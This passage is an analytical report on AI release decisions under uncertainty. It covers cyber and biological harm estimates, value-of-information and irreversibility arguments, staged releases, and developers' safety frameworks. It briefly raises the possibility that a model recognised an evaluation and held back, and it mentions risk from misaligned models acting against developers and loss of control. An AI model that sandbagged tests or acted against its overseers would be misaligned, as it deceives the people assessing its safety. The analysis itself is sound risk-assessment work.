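| Best guess for each step | Chance of getting in if the guess is exactly right | Chance if the true rate is equally likely to be 0.15 higher or lower |
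|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 56% |

With a hundred attempts instead of ten, the curve stops steepening at a lower value, p = 0.62. In both cases, the attacker's overall chance of success at that point is about 60 percent. So when a developer thinks an attack will probably fail, the curve is usually still steepening, and uncertainty about the system's capabilities raises the estimated risk.

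Total harm also depends on how many people attack and how much damage each successful attack does. Both could level off, since criminals and companies worth robbing are limited in number, and victims improve their defenses. But total harm could climb again if a more capable model let gangs move from small firms to hospitals and then to power grids. Each kind of attack would have its own S-shaped curve, and the total would look like a staircase with each step taller than the last. A little uncertainty about capability could then raise or lower expected harm, depending on where the best guess falls on a step. Uncertainty that spans several steps would usually raise it.

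Another reason to expect harm to rise faster than capability is that harm is the product of several factors. If the number of attacks, their success rate and the damage from each success all double, harm rises eightfold. This argument holds at low and middle levels of capability but fails near the top, where the success rate can no longer double.

### Adding up the damage from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues tried to put dollar figures on the curve for cyberattacks. For each kind of attack, they calculate

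expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

One estimate divides the world's cybercrime into ten kinds of attack, from phishing to national sabotage. One kind is ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The estimate assumes that without AI there would be 50,000 attempts a year, of which half would succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. It also assumes that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 10 percent more attempts, and that 60 percent of the added attempts would succeed. The extra harm would then be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

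They chose the starting figures for the ten kinds of attack so that the total would match an outside estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti made that estimate by combining a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and worldwide spending on security. For comparison, the losses people reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled $16.6 billion.

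The next table shows the calculated extra annual harm from a model of this capability, in billions of dollars. The harm depends on who can use the model and on the true size of the starting total.

| Who can use the model | Starting total of $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Anyone can use it through the company's servers | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
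| The same, with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Only vetted customers | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Only the company's own staff | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with a reference level of $1 billion a year. Each row's whole range falls on one side of that level, but they firmly defend only the conclusion that access for anyone through the company's servers would exceed it. The other rows depend on the team's own guesses about how well filters and customer checks work, whereas this row is the baseline for those guesses. Even with the smallest starting total, their other assumptions would have to be more than 13 times too high to bring the figure below $1 billion. The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If defenders used AI to cancel all the extra harm from phishing, scams and other low-skill attacks, about $18 billion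 would remain at the central estimate.

The conclusion is fairly robust, but it is weak evidence about whether harm rises faster than capability, because the calculation assumes how the two are related. If a model completes none of ten attacks on the simulated corporate network, the extra harm is $49.9 billion. Two completions give $55.9 billion and six give $67.9 billion. Each additional success adds $3 billion, so the assumed relationship is linear. A developer that gives even odds to success rates of 0 and 40 percent therefore expects $55.9 billion in extra harm, the same as one that is certain of 20 percent.

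The line is straight because Anterola and colleagues hold the number of attempts and the damage per success fixed while the success rate changes. They point out that a model working without people could attack at machine speed. The number of attempts would then depend on the model's capability rather than the number of criminals, and the line would bend upward. Nearly three quarters of their total comes from low-skill attacks, which the simulated network doesn't test, so a developer could know its model's score exactly and still be unsure about most of the harm.

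### How simulations carry the doubt through

The calculation uses a single best guess for each input. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) instead carries ranges through its calculations. The paper, produced with SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, models nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. In the scenario for ransomware against small firms, ten groups without AI each make 200 attempts a year. About 6.4 percent succeed, and each success costs about $0.8 million, for a total of roughly $100 million a year.

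Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how these numbers would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve test tasks up to a given difficulty. For each number they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. A computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each number from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times.

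Using one expert's answers throughout each run keeps a pessimist's answers together. The essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* lost this link by mixing different people's answers. Even a run that uses one expert draws each number separately from that expert's ranges, so it leaves out doubts that would affect all of the expert's answers at once. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges one such gap, that more criminals would probably join in if attacks became more likely to work. Suppose there are either 10 or 30 gangs, each gang attacks once, and attacks work either 5 or 15 percent of the time, with both values equally likely in each case. Drawing the two numbers separately gives an average of 2 successful attacks. If the higher numbers always go together, the average is 2.5.

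The experts' results had a long upper tail. The mean risk was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes. If the outcomes were lognormally distributed, the mean would be at least 2.5 times the median. Some of the data behind the scenario is even more lopsided. In a 2023 survey of firms with revenues of $10 million to $50 million, the mean ransom demand was $1.7 million and the median was $0.33 million.

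As the hypothetical AI model became more capable, the upper tail of the experts' estimates grew longer. They disagreed more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, but not about the chances of success. Murray and colleagues note that disagreement about success may not have grown simply because probabilities can't exceed 100 percent. If so, the result fits a curve in which the success rate levels off while the other factors can keep growing.

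The human experts covered only one scenario. For all nine, Murray and colleagues had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts, and these simulated experts gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. In two scenarios, AI seemed to reduce the risk. This was partly because the simulated experts expected the AI tools of 2025 to hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones used for attackers without AI. This cut off the upper tail and lowered the average, so overconfidence alone can make a system look safer.

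In most scenarios, estimated harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 than with no AI, and higher still with a model that could solve every test task. This doesn't show that harm rises faster than capability, because ranking models by the difficulty of the tasks they solve doesn't measure how much more capable one is than another. The simulated experts' explanations are more informative. For attacks on large infrastructure, they thought that the AI of 2025 couldn't help much with sophisticated break-ins, but that a model able to solve the whole test probably could. One would expect this pattern near the bottom of an S-shaped curve.

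*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* found a similar jump in a small survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. When respondents assumed that AI had made elite hacking skills widely available, their median estimate of the yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

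Estimates built from many steps can also go badly wrong. Anterola and colleagues give two figures for how often an attack on a large company succeeds. The simulated network gives 60 percent, while multiplying estimates for each phase gives 8.4 percent. They leave this sevenfold gap as an open question. The phase estimates closely match the ones Murray and colleagues use for attackers without AI, which may explain part of the gap. In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a reader guessed that experts would do better if they were given a description of the model and asked for the yearly risk. That would avoid errors from multiplying many numbers, but it would make it harder to see why two experts disagree.

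### Why biology has no dollar figure

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological weapons but decline to fill in the numbers. For cyberattacks, they can check each part of the formula against data such as breach reports or tests on a simulated network. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a full attack succeeds, and any casualty figure is hypothetical. Experts could supply estimates and ranges, but there is no record of past attacks to check them against.

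A biological attack requires a chain of stages, some of which depend mainly on information and others on materials and hands-on skill. Suppose a group has a 50 percent chance of getting the information right and a 0.2 percent chance of managing everything else. Its overall chance of success is 0.1 percent, and perfect information would raise that to at most 0.2 percent. If an AI system improves only the group's information, the risk therefore levels off early and at a low level as the system becomes more capable.

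Harm would start to rise again if AI also helped with the physical stages. Anterola and colleagues describe systems that plan gene-editing experiments, or that guide laboratory work through smart glasses and robots. None of these systems has been shown to take someone through a whole attack, but they make it less safe to assume that the physical barriers will last. The barriers may also be weaker than they look, because some stages, such as a break-in, can be completed in more than one way.

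Controlled trials could show where on this curve AI models are, but the results so far are hard to interpret. A 2024 RAND study compared attacks that teams planned with and without an AI model and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Anthropic later scored protocols written with and without its models. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning level. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful and made more serious errors.

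Anterola and colleagues warn that Anthropic used small samples and reported no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise. Opus 4.6 might also have recognized the test and held back. Suppose that in a small trial of a harmless laboratory task, 5 of 50 people succeed without AI and 8 of 50 succeed with it. The success rate is 1.6 times as high with AI, but the 95 percent interval for that ratio runs from about 0.6 to 4.6. The result would be consistent with AI lowering the success rate or making it four times as high.

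A written protocol can score higher without being more likely to succeed in practice. On a test of practical virology problems, leading models score about 52 percent and human experts about 22 percent. Yet when specialists reviewed attack plans made with the help of Mythos Preview, they judged that no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. One would expect this pattern if information is already plentiful and other stages hold people back.

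### Where AI systems may be on the curve

The evidence suggests a different position for each kind of harm. These placements are rough judgments.

| Kind of harm | What mostly limits it | Likely effect of shared doubt about capability |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and simple fraud | The number of victims and how well filters work | Small, because each success does separate damage |
| Break-ins at ordinary companies | Completing a long chain of steps without being caught | Raises the estimate if success is unlikely, and can lower it once success is likely |
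| Sabotage of major infrastructure | Rare hacking skills and access | Raises the estimate |
| Biological weapons | Materials and hands-on skill | Raises the estimate if the doubt covers the physical stages, and does little if it covers information alone |

The second row is probably changing fastest. Mythos Preview already completed the full attack on the simulated network in most of its attempts, so uncertainty about newer models' success rate on that network may not raise the estimate much. The success rate would be lower against a company with good security staff, so uncertainty could still raise the estimate there.

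### What real attacks can show

In principle, data on real attacks could test all of this. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but consistent yearly figures show no change, something is wrong with the model.

Most predicted increases in harm are too small for that test to detect. The central estimate from Anterola and colleagues is $67.9 billion of extra harm on top of $500 billion, a rise of about 14 percent. Nobody knows the starting total to within a factor of two, so a rise of that size would be undetectable. The yearly figures also vary for other reasons. According to a survey that Murray and colleagues cite, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025.

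Insurance claims are more consistent because one company records them all in the same way. The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) from Resilience, which insures businesses against cyberattacks, describes the first ransomware operation to run from start to finish without a human and the first AI model to break into a live computer system on its own, both in the first half of 2026. Resilience calls them important warnings but argues that they distort the picture of where the risk lies. Its *AI is reshaping cyber risk, but H1 2026 losses still trace to human error* (2026) attributes 7.0 percent of losses in the same months to known software flaws, the largest technical cause, and 5.4 percent to failures such as badly configured logins and weak payment controls.

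These figures don't show that AI did little harm. An employee who sends money to a criminal after reading an AI-written email has made a human error, and an AI agent can break in through a known flaw or a badly configured login as easily as a person can. The categories describe what went wrong at the victim's end and leave out what the attacker could do, which is the subject of the harm curve. The losses also cover only one insurer's customers, up to June.

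Even a perfect count of AI-assisted attacks would not show whether harm rises faster than capability. Suppose the count goes from 100 to 120 to 300 over three half-years while models improve steadily. Harm may be rising faster than capability, or criminals may have taken a year to learn to use tools they already had. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that models and attack trends are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what caused what. It advises analysts to record both the best downloadable model and the best closed model at each date. A downloadable model could help separate the two explanations, because its weights stay the same after release. If attacks that use one such model keep increasing long after its release, the increase can't be due to better models, though it might be due to better tools.

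Narrower predictions are easier to check. One SaferAI scenario implies that once AI models can solve all the tasks in BountyBench, a set of tests based on real software flaws, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and lock a victim's files. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the increase should be large enough for firms that track these groups to notice.

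## Whether waiting and testing reduce the uncertainty

Better tests and counts of real attacks take time, so a developer that is unsure about its model has to decide whether to wait for them. Uncertainty can be a good reason to delay a release even when it leaves the risk estimate unchanged, because the developer may learn something that changes its decision. The strength of that reason depends on what the developer would learn by waiting and whether it could undo the release later.

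### What a test is worth

In the earlier example, the developer's model would bring a benefit of 1 and has a 0.8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with a harm of 100, so the expected value of releasing it now is 0.2. Suppose an instant test could show for certain whether the model would cause the catastrophe. The developer would release the model in the 99.2 percent of cases where the test clears it and withhold it in the rest, for an expected value of 0.992 before the price of the test. The difference, about 0.79, is the value of information, the most the developer should pay for the test. Ordering the test doesn't change the developer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which stays at 0.8 percent until the result is known.

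Real tests make mistakes. If a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones, releasing only unflagged models gives

0.992 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.008 × 0.2 × (−99) = 0.73,

so the test is worth 0.53. Real tests also take time. Suppose the model is useful for a year before a better one replaces it. Each month of delay then costs a twelfth of the benefit, while the possible catastrophe stays just as likely and as costly.

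| Test | Gain over releasing now, if the result is instant | If it takes 3 months | If it takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Catches 80% of dangerous models, flags 10% of safe ones | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Catches 30% of dangerous models, flags 10% of safe ones | 0.14 | −0.09 | −0.20 |

If the weakest test also flagged 25 percent of safe models, it would be worth nothing even if it were free and instant. A flagged model would have a 0.96 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, still below the 1 percent break-even level, so the developer would release the model whatever the result.

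A capability test also resolves only part of the uncertainty. The 0.8 percent risk might combine an 8 percent chance that the model has a dangerous capability with a 10 percent chance that someone then uses it to cause the catastrophe. A perfect capability test is then worth 0.72, because the developer would withhold a model that had the capability. But the risk might instead combine an 80 percent chance of the capability with a 1 percent chance that someone uses it. Releasing a model with the capability would then exactly break even, so the developer would gain nothing from the test. Doubt about capability therefore justifies waiting only in the first case, although the risk estimate is the same in both.

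### Choices that can't be undone

Economists first made this argument about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered developments that permanently damage the environment. Preserving the land leaves the choice open, and a planner who expects to learn more about the land's value should count that as an extra benefit, which they called quasi-option value. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that even planners with no aversion to risk will choose the irreversible option too often if they replace uncertain values with their averages, a result known as the irreversibility effect.

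*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a short proof. Let B₀ be the future benefit of leaving the land alone and B₁ the future benefit of developing it. A planner who will learn both values before choosing expects E[max(B₀, B₁)], while one who has to choose now expects max(E[B₀], E[B₁]). The first amount is at least as large as the second, by Jensen's inequality, because the maximum is a convex function. In the release example the two figures are 0.992 and 0.2. The convexity comes from the freedom to pick the better option, so the argument needs no assumption about how harm grows with capability.

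Fisher adds that the option to postpone has value only if the planner learns something by waiting and can still act on it. An open-weight release fails the second condition, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, although that won't undo harm already done. Delay can also cause permanent losses.

Some opponents of AI regulation want lawmakers to wait until experts can quantify the risks. Tokson replies that governments have acted on rough estimates before, for example on pandemics and genetic modification. The irreversibility effect favors delaying whichever choice is harder to reverse, and a legislature can repeal a testing rule more easily than anyone can recall a model's weights after release.

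Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that when a choice is all or nothing, the prospect of better information never favors the irreversible option. When the choice is a matter of degree, that prospect can favor either more or less irreversible commitment. In one of Epstein's examples, a woman decides how much of her wealth to spend before she learns what return her savings will earn. She can't recover money she has spent, so she has a reason to save more and use the information when it comes. But the information also improves her prospects, so she can afford to spend more today. In Epstein's model, expecting better information leads her to save more if her coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is 1.

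In the general condition, J(x, ξ) is the best result she can expect if she chooses x today and later holds beliefs ξ. Better information raises the best x if the slope of J with respect to x is convex in ξ, and lowers it if the slope is concave. If the slope is neither, the direction depends on the details. A developer could be in the woman's position. If it expects to have reliable monitoring for misuse next year, it might reasonably release more widely now, because it would catch problems sooner.

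Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) defend the original result in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. They show that conditions later economists had treated as necessary for the effect are only sufficient, and argue that the true exceptions are special cases of little practical importance. It is therefore reasonable to presume in favor of flexibility when applying the effect to AI, although no theorem covers every partial release.

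### Learning by waiting or by releasing

In all of these models, information arrives by itself. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply that assumption to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in which case some sectors using it can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how advanced the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. A sector should switch once its yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck.

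In their numerical example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous at the start, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back to the old one, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points higher. Faster growth justifies a slower rollout because it increases the possible damage, and because a few years' delay matters less when the future is much richer.

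Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even when expected damage is small. This supports a longer delay without requiring a higher estimate of harm. The figures of 40 and 60 years deserve less weight because they depend on bad news taking decades to arrive and on society learning at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman made the second assumption for simplicity and list learning from early use as a topic for later work.

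Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that some harms appear only when AI is in use. In Gans's model, society chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of full adoption that society allows in that period. Gans calls this learning by doing and contrasts it with "lab learning", which can happen without releasing the AI.

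The next table applies this model to a benefit of 1 per period and damage of 4 per period if AI is harmful, with no discounting. For lab learning, it assumes that researchers have an even chance of discovering any harm during the first period.

| How society learns, and whether it can undo a release | Best first-period release if the chance of harm is 20% | If it is 28% |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | Full | None |
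| Lab learning, reversible | Full | None |
| Lab learning, irreversible | None | None |
| Learning by doing, reversible | Full | Full |
| Learning by doing, irreversible | 67% | 43% |

If the chance of harm is 28 percent, release loses 0.12 per period on average, so nobody should get the technology if people can't learn from its release. If a full release would reveal the truth and society could reverse it, society would accept the average loss of 0.12 in the first period for a 72 percent chance of gaining 1 in the second. So the same uncertainty can justify full release, partial release or no release, depending on how people learn and what they can undo.

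Each assumption fits some of what a developer doesn't know. A company can learn a lot about its model's hacking skills before release by testing it on a practice network. But it can't use such tests to learn how many criminals would use the model or how quickly defenders would adapt. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use. Uncertainty about capability is therefore a better reason to wait than uncertainty about how people will respond.

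Learning by doing also suits harms that occur in small increments. In Gans's model, stopping after the first period avoids all of the second period's damage. But if the first clear sign of danger is an epidemic, switching off the AI system would come too late to prevent most of the harm. Failed attempts and near misses would be more useful signals, if someone noticed them.

### Releasing in stages

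Developers stage a release to learn from use while limiting the damage. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) work out when a regulator should require a staged release. They measure an AI system's misalignment by a number φ that is zero on average, and assume that harm is proportional to φ², so expected harm is proportional to the variance of φ. Their model thus assumes that more uncertainty means more expected harm, which the first view has to argue for.

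When uncertainty is low, the regulator in this model allows full release at once. When it is high, the regulator limits the first release to a trial, then approves or withdraws the model based on what the trial shows. After an informative trial, expected harm is proportional to

φ̂² + σ̂²,

where φ̂ is the new best guess and σ̂² is the remaining variance. The regulator may therefore withdraw a model whose trial found little wrong if the trial left too much uncertainty.

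Guerreiro and colleagues find that some trial is always worthwhile when uncertainty is high, because they assume that the first few users provide the most information. In one version of their formula, a trial with 1 percent of the users needed for certainty has a 10 percent chance of being informative, and one with 25 percent has a 50 percent chance. These chances seem too high for rare harms. If one user in a million would do something catastrophic, a trial with a thousand random users has a 0.1 percent chance of including such a person.

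They argue that taxes on harm can't replace the trial. A developer that thinks its model is safe expects to owe little, so the tax hardly restrains it. The regulator could correct for this optimism if it knew the developer's beliefs, but developers would have a reason to misreport them.

If a release can't be reversed, Guerreiro and colleagues no longer recommend a trial. The regulator should then allow the release if expected benefits exceed expected harm and forbid it otherwise. Gans still sees value in a partial release, because it can provide information about whether to expand. They differ because Guerreiro and colleagues model irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, which also removes any later decision that the information could improve. Gans keeps the later decision about whether to extend the technology to people who don't have it yet, which seems closer to what a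 developer faces.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as a real example of a trial. Choosing trusted organizations as first users lowers the danger, but it limits what the company learns, because their use of the model won't show how criminals would use it. A restricted release may do more good by giving defenders a head start than by teaching the company about the model's risks.

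*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of open-weight releases, includes such a head start. During a window of length τ, selected defenders finish putting the AI system to use with probability 1 − e^(−μτ), where μ is the rate at which they do so. If they take half a year on average, 39 percent finish within three months, 63 percent within six and 86 percent within a year. Each added month helps less than the last, while the loss from delay grows by the same amount every month, so the window should eventually end. The model also allows for defenders who obtain a substitute elsewhere.

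A trial is useful only if its results can stop the wider release. Similarly, *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, counts a staged investment as an option only if the possible loss is limited and the firm has a real choice later about whether to continue. A company that has already promised its customers the full release does not have that choice.

### The case against delay

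Even if delay reduces the uncertainty, people who would have used the model go without it. In the release example, even a perfect test isn't worth waiting for if it takes longer than about nine and a half months.

Competition further reduces the value of waiting. Suppose that if the developer withholds a dangerous model, there is an even chance that a competitor will cause the same catastrophe with a similar one. Releasing the model then adds an expected loss of only 0.4 instead of 0.8, so release is worth 0.6, and the value of a perfect test falls from 0.79 to 0.39. This calculation is sound for a single company, but if every company discounts the harm because another would cause it anyway, they may all skip tests that they would be better off running together.

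The most damaging objection is that waiting and testing may not reduce the uncertainty. At the rate of progress Faisal reports, the length of tasks that models can finish will roughly triple in the six months evaluators might need to build a harder test. The new test may suit the model it was built for but already be too easy for the latest one.

This objection is weaker against holding back one finished model, because the model's weights don't change while testers study it. Testers can learn more about it each month, even if better tools also make it more capable. But a developer that keeps training stronger models may be just as uncertain about its next release. To reduce that uncertainty, it would also have to slow development or improve its tests faster than its models.

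In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks how much such a slowdown would improve safety. Gan separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of having a model in use. A pause stops the first while it lasts, but the second continues every month. Slowing down therefore helps only if researchers use the time to make models safer.

In Gan's scenario, a company has to keep the monthly chance of losing control of AI below a ceiling. It also can't reach any level of capability more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the company has at most 30. Without new safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so the company would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all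 of the company's computing power, the research takes at least 17 months. If safety research is half as productive, it takes at least 34 months, and the company can't meet both limits.

One policy does keep both promises. It puts safety research first, then repeats the full-speed development path with a smaller share of a growing supply of computing power. Even if safety research is barely productive enough for this to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, which amounts to 13 percent of the value over five years. These figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than on measurements. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces danger, so a regulator would have to set the length of a pause without knowing how much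 safer it would make the system.

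## How companies and regulators have decided with wide error bars

Since 2025, AI companies have repeatedly had to decide how to handle models whose test results were unclear. At first they mostly added safeguards without changing their risk estimates. Later some also published overall risk ratings, which make it harder to tell whether a company is being cautious or believes the risk is higher.

### Acting as though a model had crossed the line

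Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) stated the rule-out view almost word for word and put the burden of proof on the company. A model could keep the basic protections only if tests showed it was "sufficiently far below" the capability thresholds. If Anthropic could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

Anthropic's policy limited how much uncertainty could raise a model's required protections. An inconclusive result moved the model up one level, and Anthropic then had to run further tests to confirm that it didn't need the level above that. Without a limit like this, a developer that couldn't rule anything out would have to give every model its strictest protections.

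The rule also applied only where Anthropic had set a threshold. It had not set one for cyberattacks, because it didn't know what level of ability would call for stronger safeguards, or whether the same ability might help defenders enough to make those safeguards unnecessary. The rule therefore required safeguards when Anthropic was unsure whether a model could help make a biological weapon, but only further study when it was unsure how much harm a model's hacking skills would do.

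Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, 2025, and the company applied it eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company was "no longer comfortable ruling out the need for ASL-3 safeguards" for Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was the next level up, with filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic still felt able to rule out the need for these safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model.

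In one of the trials behind that judgment, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans.

| | Average score | Ratio to internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 25% | 1 |
| With Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |
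| Level that Anthropic linked to ASL-3 | 70% | 2.8 |

Opus 4 fell short of the line, and every participant's plan still contained critical failures. But the top of its range, 76 percent, is over the line, while the top of Sonnet 4's range is only 53 percent. A rule based on the upper limit therefore leads to the decisions Anthropic made. A company that waited for proof of danger could have left Opus 4 with the basic protections after seeing the same table.

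Google DeepMind's safety framework allows for uncertainty by setting an "alert threshold" below each "critical capability level", which early-warning tests should detect first. In June 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. It thought a revised model might reach the critical level in the next few months, and it began to prepare.

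The faster models improve, the lower a company has to set its alert. If it tests every three months and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reports for 2026, the longest horizon grows by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, between tests. To get a warning in time, the company would have to set the alert at about 56 percent of the level it believes dangerous. If its tests also measure only half of the true horizon, the alert has to be at about 28 percent.

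In July 2025, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards for that class. OpenAI defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It wrote in the system card that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could do this, and called the decision precautionary.

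OpenAI and Anthropic did much the same thing but described it differently. Anthropic's phrase "act as though" shows that the company has not reached a conclusion. OpenAI's label "High" sounds like a finding about the system, so someone who saw only the label would have thought OpenAI believed something it had not established.

### Why Anthropic turned to risk reports

By February 2026, when Anthropic announced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had decided that capability thresholds were a poor way to run the whole policy. It explained that models had come close to several thresholds without clearly crossing them, and that the science of testing was too immature to show whether they had. Anthropic could still add safeguards as a precaution. But governments and other companies had not been persuaded to do the same when the risk was uncertain, and Anthropic did not think it could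 implement the most demanding safeguards alone.

The old policy had relied on a shortcut for one of these thresholds, the automation of AI research. Anthropic could rule it out by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The shortcut works while models are weak, but METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. At that level, a company has to answer the much harder question of whether the model can do a researcher's job.

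Version 3 replaced the yes-or-no question with a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's models, including those it uses only internally, and considers their capabilities and safeguards together. Anthropic then estimates both the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose and the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own.

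This lets a company say more about an ambiguous result than "ruled out" or "not ruled out", but it also means that such a result no longer forces the company to act. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that version 3 abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

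Both are right about what the change did. A fixed rule is most useful when the evidence is unclear, because a company under commercial pressure can then most easily convince itself of the interpretation that suits it. But a rule that requires very burdensome measures whenever a test is inconclusive will require them for every new model once the tests saturate.

### Sixteen opinions

In its first report under the new policy, in February 2026, Anthropic rated three of four kinds of risk "very low", adding "but not negligible" for two of them. It rated the fourth, novel chemical and biological weapons, "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help anyone make such a weapon, but called the threat itself inherently uncertain. The company published this rating six months before the change that drew attention.

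The evidence for the automated research rating was running out. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research tests. In another set, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that the model could match an entry-level researcher, and it scored 0.613.

Under a strict rule-out, that score would have settled the matter, at least for that test. The score meant that the test could no longer rule out the ability to replace a researcher. It didn't show that Opus 4.6 had that ability, since the test's designer had set the line by judgment and a rule-out line is supposed to sit below the real danger. Anthropic instead based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, who were asked whether, with three months of work on tools, the model would have a better than even chance of standing in for an entry-level researcher. None of them thought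 so, according to Anthropic. They said the model couldn't manage a vague week-long task or judge what to work on first.

In its original review of this part of the report, METR called the evidence "inadequate". It criticized the survey's size, its framing and the coarseness of its answers, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also pointed out that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

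The coarseness of the answers is a bigger problem than the missing one. If all 16 people had put the chance of a usable replacement at 45 percent, all 16 would have answered no, and Anthropic would have reported the same unanimous result. But a 45 percent chance of crossing a threshold is not very low. The survey showed only that no respondent put the chance above 50 percent, and a rating of "very low" needed much stronger evidence.

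METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. In its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it still found the conclusion poorly supported. A risk estimate can therefore be about right while the published case for it is weak, and the strength of that case matters when deciding how much to trust the next estimate.

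### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic began rating the danger from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, a little earlier. The first rating appeared in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which the company published as practice for later obligations.

| Date | Rating of the risk from misaligned models |
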